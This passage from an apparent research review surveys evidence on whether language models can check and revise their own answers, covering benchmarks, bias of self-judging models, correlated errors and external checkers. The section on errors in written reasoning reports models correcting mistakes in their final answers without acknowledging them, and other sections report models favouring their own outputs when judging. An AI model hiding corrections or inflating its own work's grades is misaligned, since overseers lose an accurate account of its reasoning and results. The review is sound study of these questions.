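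Many studies did not meet these conditions. Some asked a model to remove harmful content from a response but had not told it to avoid such content when writing that response. Others gave the model a search engine only for the revision, although it could have used one for the first answer. Running a program to find its bugs is fairer, because nobody can run a program before the model has written it.

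Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone enabled models to correct their mistakes on general tasks. Revision did work when models had reliable external feedback or large-scale training in correcting mistakes. They made an exception for tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. They expected the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, to be another exception.

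### Planning and graph colouring

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own answers to the Game of 24. The paper also tested graph colouring, where connected points in a network must have different colours; Blocksworld, which requires planning how to restack blocks; and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same planning problems by giving the actions unrelated names.

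GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program that applies the rules without error judged the solutions. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without feedback, asking it the same question until the program accepted an answer or it had made 15 attempts. The table shows accuracy (%) on 100 problems of each kind.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 judges | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | Fresh attempts, program judges |
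|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, often because it counted connections that weren't in the graph. Its verdicts were still 72% accurate, because most of the solutions it judged were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. Its balanced accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. On Blocksworld, where self-critique did help, it accepted 85% of correct plans and only 19% of wrong ones.

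The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, which should be accurate enough for filtering to help. But those figures probably cover a wide range of puzzles, while the main test used 100 fairly hard ones, on which GPT-4's judgement may have been worse.

In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, GPT-4 reached 87% accuracy when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 72% when given up to 25 fresh attempts. GPT-4 could evidently use specific criticism on this task when it was reliable. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little.

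The program has the same role as the answer key in the 2023 experiments. But it needs only the rules of the puzzle, so people can use such a checker on problems they haven't solved.

### How many answers does revision repair and spoil?

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested revision in 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school maths problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a description of correlations. Not every model was tested on all three sets, so the study covered 82 combinations of model and question set. The models revised their answers without tools or correctness labels.

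An answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right or change from right to wrong. Only the two changes affect accuracy. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs (the recovery rate), and H the share of correct answers that it spoils (the harm rate). Of all the answers, a share 1 − A starts out wrong, and revision repairs R of these. A share A starts out right, and revision spoils H of these. So:

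change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

Suppose revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 20 points and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 17.5. A model that starts at 90% gains 4 points and loses 4.5, so it ends up half a point worse. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers repaired and H is the share of correct answers spoiled. In this example, that is about 89%.

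The table applies this to some of Zhang's results. All figures are percentages, except the change, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 40.1 | 3.3 | +11.2 | 92 |
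| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 | 87 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. Revision still lowered the larger model's accuracy, because it started with many correct answers and few wrong ones.

Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The BoolQ count is high partly because all but one of the models began above 80% accuracy. In a separate test with 11 models, Zhang kept the first BoolQ answers fixed and tried five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least.

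### Weak first answers

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that Llama-3.1-8B scored 82% on GSM8K with its first answers. In Zhang's study, the same model started at 17% and reached only 43% after revision, which makes its 25.5-point gain look less impressive. Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar difference, with 22% in Zhang's study and 90% in Tie's. Tie and colleagues used only about 100 of the problems, but that can't explain differences of more than 60 points.

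This is probably because Zhang's setup drew out much less of what the models could do. At least one of the GSM8K runs limited answers to 256 tokens and didn't use the chat format. The second pass may have let Llama do work that a better first prompt would have allowed.

The gains on Corr2Cause may instead have come from the revision prompt, which told models to correct an answer that the premise didn't justify and so may have pushed them towards saying no. Three models started with exactly the same accuracy, 84.77%, and two of them stayed there after revision. We would expect this if they said no to every question and 84.77% of the causal claims were invalid. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, which is still lower than a model would score by always saying no.

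Zhang also reports gaps in the records, and could check the results answer by answer for only two of the 82 combinations. In one of these, OLMo-3-7B got 533 problems right both before and after revision, because a rule kept its first answer unless its response clearly indicated a change, and none did. The transition counts in the table above come from different summaries than the main accuracy figures. An older chart shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, while the main results show it rising slightly to 36.1%. These problems make individual results uncertain, but the formula is arithmetic and doesn't depend on them.

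### CorrectBench

Tie and colleagues built CorrectBench to compare methods of revision across common sense, science, maths and programming. They averaged the results over several models. Self-Refine improved on the first answers in all six question sets they tested it on, by 1 to 22 points. Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy on five of six, by as much as 19 points, while a version with tools raised it on all six.

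The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The first answers scored below that, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format that revision may have fixed.

Tie and colleagues also report how often revision repaired and spoiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. They used Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its answer and then answers them. On GPQA, this repaired 32% of wrong answers and spoiled 8% of correct ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it repaired 52% and spoiled 7%. If these rates apply to the model's first answers in the main test, the formula gives a gain of 19 points on GPQA, where the model started at 32% accuracy, and almost none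 on HotpotQA, where it started at 88%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning was often competitive with revision and took less time. On 150 harder maths problems, it scored 69.5% with an average of 1,804 tokens, while Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0% with 2,019. Revision did better there with a similar number of tokens, but only by about eight problems. The benchmark's tables are also inconsistent about whether Reflexion without tools helps or hurts in maths, so small differences are unreliable.

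### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

More recent evidence supports the idea that revision works best when checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, including Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that meet every condition in a list, such as "x1 is true or x4 is false". Checking a set of values is much easier than finding one that works.

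Revision raised every model's accuracy on SAT problems, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large. The models turned a correct solution into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had rejected nearly all of its correct graph colourings, although these are also easy to check in principle. Newer models may be better at long checks.

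The gains were smaller and less consistent on other tasks. Across 23 types of reasoning problem, the average change ranged from a 16-point gain on puzzles about matching people with their attributes to a 4-point loss on film recommendations. Revision tended to help more on tasks that two language models had rated easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time when asked to reconsider, and its score fell slightly.

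Stav and colleagues kept hints about the answer out of the revision prompts, but some still gave more guidance than the first prompts. On SAT, the first prompt only asked for values that met every condition, while the revision prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one. On some of the reasoning problems, the first prompt asked for a short answer and the revision prompt invited the model to reason. The study also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same amount of computation. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from finding errors.

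### Results on newer models

Stronger models often have less to gain from revision. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 97% to 100% on SAT and by only 1 to 1.5 points on the reasoning problems. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because the model corrected wrong answers to 10.6% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 9.3%.

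However, letting a model reason before it answers doesn't always remove the benefit of revision. In *BiVerify* (2026), Self-Refine raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on 170 competition maths problems from 37.6% to 41.2%, or six more problems, when the model's thinking mode was on. With thinking off, the score stayed at 36.5%. We would expect the opposite if reasoning had already caught the errors that revision can fix, but six problems is too few to be confident.

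External feedback also helps newer models if they act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links they cite work. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links, about the same as the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-5-nano finished with 7.5%; it used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

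### Errors left in written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a final answer, so writing the final answer gives them another chance to correct a mistake. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by inserting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open-weight models. In one example, the error led the model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

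Phan and colleagues use the term hidden self-correction for cases where a model corrects an error in its reasoning without saying so. On school maths problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected itself in its written reasoning. Hidden self-correction persisted on new problems that the models couldn't have memorised, and also when the researchers hid the original question so that the models had to rely on the faulty reasoning.

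The models rarely corrected their own errors in this way. When the researchers inserted nothing, the models gave a correct answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all problems. That figure is low partly because the reasoning was usually right, but even when a model's own reasoning reached the wrong conclusion, its final answer was correct at most 11% of the time.

A capable model would almost never write 3 + 4 = 6, so an inserted error like this should be much easier to notice than a mistake the model found plausible. Phan and colleagues also found that strengthening a particular direction in the models' activations helped the models recover from inserted errors. For Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the altered school maths problems from 77% to nearly 90%. Gains on ordinary maths tests were mostly small. The experiment is good evidence that models can override a mistake in their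 reasoning without saying so, but it is a poor measure of how often they correct mistakes they made themselves.

### What else can explain a gain?

A model can fix errors without detecting them. Suppose it has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. If it ignores its first answers and tries every question again, it will fix half of its errors and replace half of its correct answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy will stay at 50%. If it retries only the questions that an answer key marks wrong, its accuracy will rise to 75%, even though the model hasn't detected any errors itself.

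A recovery rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the success rate of a fresh attempt that uses an equally good prompt. If the revision prompt explains the task better, allows more reasoning or implies that the answer is wrong, the improvement may have nothing to do with self-grading. A better prompt may still reveal an ability the model already had, as it probably did for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but the model could then have shown that ability without grading its answer.

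Researchers also need to compare revision with a method that uses the same amount of computation. A common control is majority voting, in which they sample several answers independently and take the most common one, so the model doesn't have to judge any answers. Huang and colleagues compared this with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on school maths and majority voting scored 88.2%.

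Counting responses is a rough measure of computation, because a critique may be much longer than an answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) instead compared each method's accuracy with that of repeated sampling using the same number of tokens. Self-Refine and Reflexion both did worse than sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A second test kept the sampled answers the same and changed only how the final one was chosen. Letting the model choose gave worse results than picking the most common answer, so the problem was the models' judgement rather than a lack of computation.

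The result may not hold for better models or better ways of revising. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On one set of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 11.7 points higher with this method than with a vote over 20 answers, using nearly the same number of tokens. On two other sets, it scored within a point of the vote with less than a quarter of the tokens. A vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, but a model that revises can still move away from that answer if it has some sign that the answer is wrong.

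## Why do models misjudge their own answers?

A model that revises its answer needs some sign that the answer is wrong, and its own judgment is often unreliable. Sometimes the only problem is a misplaced YES/NO threshold, which is easy to correct. Other causes affect which answers the model favors, and moving the threshold doesn't remove them.

### The mistake that approves itself

If a model has learned incorrectly that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably give that answer and then grade it as correct, because both steps rely on the same error.

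Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of them because of misconceptions like this one. An independent verifier, whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, rejects 80 of the 100 and lets 20 through. A verifier that shares the misconceptions also rejects 80% of the other 40 answers, but it approves all 60 that the misconceptions caused, so it lets 68 through. If the model also gives 100 correct answers and each verifier accepts 90 of them, the accepted answers are 82% correct with the independent verifier and 57% correct with the other. A second round of checking widens the gap. If the new check makes fresh mistakes, about 4 wrong answers survive in the independent case, but about 62 survive when the misconceptions are shared.

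*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, provides some evidence for this. The more closely two models' written solutions resembled each other, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that solved more problems also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where any judge would struggle to spot the error.

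Many newer models also check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These models have often already checked their work and missed the errors left in the final answer, so it isn't surprising that another check by the same model finds few of them.

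### Favouring its own text

A model may also rate an answer too highly because it wrote the answer itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news article summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 500 examples raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

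That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The researchers tested this more directly by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as theirs. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2. Reversing the order of the two summaries also changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%, so the researchers averaged the scores over both orders.

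*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that current models can identify an author from a single text, not just from pairs of summaries, so removing the author's name may not hide who wrote an answer.

A model may score its own answers higher because they are better, not because it is biased. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another answers 60%. A perfect judge would approve 20 percentage points more of the first model's answers, even if that model were the judge. To show bias, researchers have to compare answers of equal quality or rule out quality another way. Panickssery and colleagues ruled it out by having two models judge the same pairs of summaries. The rates at which the models preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 prefers its own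 60% of the time, they can't both be right about which are better. At least one of them is biased, or they apply different standards.

The same reasoning helps interpret the results of *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when their source text is flawed. Four models created the test items by altering questions and passages, for example by adding a contradiction, and each model checked the items against seven criteria. The average pass rate was 91.0% for a model's own items and 82.1% for others'. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with 75.7% for its own items and 97.3% in cross-evaluation. If the averages give the four models equal weight, the pass rate for the other three must have been about 19 percentage points higher on average for their own items.

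Muhamed and colleagues matched the items by source question, type of flaw and severity, but they had no independent measure of each item's quality, so Claude's figures alone can't show whether it was biased against its own work. The two averages are more informative because every model contributes to both as author and as judge, so general differences in quality and strictness should largely cancel out. The remaining difference comes from something specific to models judging their own items, which could be favouritism or an error the model makes in both roles. For example, a model that misunderstands what makes a question ambiguous will write a bad item and then pass it.

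Models seem to favour their own answers less when a clear rule settles what counts as good. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave four mid-range models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. They collected 85 drafts that broke a rule, each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix it. The model that wrote the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, and a model from another family rejected it 20.4% of the time. If anything, models were more willing to accept corrections to their own drafts, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rejection rates runs from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher for the model that wrote the draft.

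Guey and Bougault acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Models acting as authors all rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, while the outside models rejected between 9% and 44%. The result therefore depends heavily on how strict the outside models were.

### How the question is framed

Even when the answer stays the same, a model's response to it can depend on where it appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3. When the same statement appeared as its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it. Tsui measures the difference as:

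blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error it has to correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently fix many of these errors. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

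Tsui traces the problem to post-training data. In five common sets of training examples, the median example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 or more. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the test was mostly maths and very few of the examples were.

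The benchmark doesn't quite test self-grading, because nobody asked the models whether their replies were correct. A finished reply doesn't invite a response the way a user's wrong sum does. Every item also contained an error, so the benchmark can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

The inserted errors also make the effect of framing look larger than it probably is in practice. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. For most of the rest, the model either lacked the knowledge to correct the error or repeated it.

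In one experiment in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote code to fix problems in software projects and gave each fix an explicit rating of how likely it was to be correct. The projects' tests then showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its fixes in a new conversation, it ranked working ones above broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated each fix in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The fall came mostly from higher ratings for broken fixes.

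The layout of the conversation can't explain this by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. In a related test, telling a model that it had written some code also made little difference to its ratings of the code. The misjudgment seems to depend on the combination of a model's own answer and the conversation in which the model wrote it. Grading in a new conversation is therefore an easy precaution, although it doesn't reduce shared error.

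A model's judgment also depends on how it is asked to give its score. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking a model whether another model's answers to exam-style questions were right. For answers from Gemma 3 27B, the probability of a "yes" verdict differed from actual accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points. Asking the judging model to state a percentage instead reduced this gap to 16 points and slightly improved how well its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.738 against 0.707). For answers from Llama-3.1 8B, the gap shrank by a similar amount, but the ranking didn't improve.

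The confidence a model states as a percentage can also tell us almost nothing about whether its answer is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but reported an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong matches. The models may do better on other tasks, since this one was unusual and used only three texts, chosen because the youngest writer wrote the most formally.

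### Does a model have special access to itself?

A model might also have an advantage over outside judges if it has information about itself that they lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models to predict features of their own answers without writing the answers first. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of what it would write to continue a sentence from Wikipedia, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money.

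Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common outcome. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o improved from 33% to 49% on new sets of questions. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same examples to see whether they could learn to predict a model as well as it predicted itself. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers used further training to change a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

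The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as a story, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks that involve self-knowledge.

One possible mechanism is that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the required feature. This would help little with judging correctness, because a model that can predict it will answer "Sydney" still has no reason to think that Sydney is wrong.

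Xiao and colleagues tested directly whether models have special access to the correctness of their own answers, and concluded that they have little or none. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well. Because neither model beat that baseline, the comparison can't show whether Llama has special access.

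The comparison that included the answers is more useful. Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more about the subjects. Knowing the right answer mattered more than having written the answer being judged.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for special access in the activations instead. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Across whole test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the three models they mainly studied, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions. A probe using another model's activations could therefore do well just by picking up that other model's chance of answering correctly.

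The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect one. On maths problems they had no advantage. This pattern is plausible because models store different obscure facts, while a hard maths problem tends to be hard for all of them. It also fits the small amount of self-knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues found in a similar comparison of two models.

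The 5% figure probably overstates the practical value. The other model's chance of success is a misleading clue on these questions by design, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The figure also isn't evidence that a model uses this information when it grades its own answer.

### What a different judge repairs

Using a different model as the judge removes the effect of grading an answer in the conversation that produced it, and usually much of the bias from a model's preference for its own text. The second model can also catch misconceptions that only the first one has. Consistent with this, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that judges from other model families bring larger gains than self-grading, especially in maths and logic.

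Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

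Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that give the right answer will both count as wrong and appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. But it is unlikely to explain agreement as high as 60% across so many models.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Weaker models scored too high because they shared some of the key's wrong answers. The inflation was often largest for models from the same company as the marking model. Stronger models scored too low because they lost marks whenever they were right and the marking model was wrong.

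Overlapping training data is one possible cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests it, similar post-training and similar architecture as reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar forecasting errors. Their errors on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These numbers overstate how many mistakes the models share, because the study defines an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. By that definition, two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither made a mistake.

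Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a standard estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

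*SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with a panel of 21 judges, some of which were the same or related models with different prompts. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still did better than any single judge. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for an existing model. As the panel grows, the number of independent votes given by the formula approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors. At the between-family correlation of 0.34, that limit is about three votes, even if every judge comes from a different family.

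## What can supply a capability that is missing?

A better judge helps only if some model produces a right answer for it to pick. When a model lacks a fact or procedure it needs, something else has to supply it. The four main remedies add different things.

| Remedy | What it adds | Changes the weights? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or rule in the prompt | The missing content itself | No | Someone has to know it already |
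| External feedback | Whether, and sometimes where, an answer fails | No | The model still has to find a better answer |
| Training on the model's own grades | More consistent use of what the model has learned | Yes | It can reinforce the model's errors |
| Training on outside data or rewards | Facts, worked solutions or verdicts on answers | Yes | Rewards need some success to build on |

### Teaching a rule in the prompt

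Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave each a meaningless name. One of them, func_16, shortens runs of the same letter, so "aabbc" becomes "abc". A model that sees only the name can't know this, and asking it to check its answer gives it no information about the rule. With the definition in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could write correct solutions. The researchers then deleted the definitions and trained the model on those solutions, so that it learned to apply each function from its name without the definition.

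Some prompts that ask a model to grade its answer also teach it a rule. For example, "check that no letter appears twice in a row" tells the model part of what func_16 does, while "Is this answer correct?" does not. If a model improves after a prompt that contains a rule, the rule may be the cause rather than the grading.

Teaching a model the separate skills in a task may not be enough for it to do the whole task. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that when a prompt teaches separate skills by example, success on a combined task depends on whether the model recognises that the task combines them and matches each skill to the right step.

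### What an outside checker adds

When a model grades a program it has written, it is predicting what the program will do. Running the program is more reliable, because a model makes mistakes over thousands of steps and a computer almost never does. The model's misconceptions also don't affect how the computer runs the program. The output follows from the program and its input, so running it may add no information in the strict sense of the data-processing inequality. If someone else wrote the tests, their expected results do add information in that sense.

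Suppose one answer in 1,000 is correct. If a model accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the filtering formula gives an accuracy of 0.4% among the answers it accepts. With a checker that makes no mistakes, the accuracy is 100%.

A proof checker comes close to this ideal. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Because a computer could check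 the steps, nobody had to trust Claude's opinion of its own proof or read all 17 million lines.

Checkers also have limits. A program can pass every test and fail on an input nobody tried. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Neither kind of checker supplies the ideas for a better attempt.

### Why good feedback often fails

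Even detailed and accurate feedback often leaves errors in place. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. (Jiang also led the experiment on picking the best of four answers.) They compared three kinds of feedback:

- **Correctness only.** The model learned just that its answer was wrong.
- **Its own explanation.** The model received the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback on its mistake.
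- **A stronger model's explanation.** GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback from the same material.

A filter removed the final answer from the feedback before the next attempt. The model had access to the answer key when it wrote the second kind of feedback, so this is not self-grading, although the paper calls it "self-generated".

Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. It reached 73.3% on competition maths problems, a gain of 26.7 points, and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a gain of 10.6 points.

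The GPQA result also shows that the model used the simplest feedback badly. It must have scored about 86% with that feedback, but with four options, a program that crossed off each wrong choice would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues report that on other multiple-choice tests, models often went back to the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong.

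Even with the best feedback, every model finished below the accuracy it would have reached by using that feedback fully. The best models fell 15–25% short of that target on competition maths and 3–8% short on GPQA. The models did worst at multiplying five-digit numbers as if the digits were hexadecimal (base 16, where 15 × 3 is 3F). No model got above 20%, although both versions of Claude 3.7 became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. Some of the hexadecimal feedback was faulty, but the researchers allowed for this in the target.

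To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the task and version, to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't use it. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels.

"Resistance" suggests that the model could have used the feedback, which the experiment doesn't establish. A student who learns that step three is wrong may still not know how to do it, and a model in that position would also be called resistant. The researchers found no link between persistent errors and the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding those already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

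### Training a model to judge itself

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. One rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded only correct verdicts on the model's own answers. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six maths tests, followed by accuracy at judging a different model's solutions.

| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
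|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge improved solving about as much as training to solve did, even though it never rewarded a solution. The 7B model also needed about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve barely improved the smallest model's judging and made the 3B model's worse. But it raised the 7B model's judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to judge did, so the paper's general claim that learning to solve doesn't improve judging doesn't hold for that model.

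The gains in solving were modest. On one set of 500 maths problems, the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2% by majority vote. It scored 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

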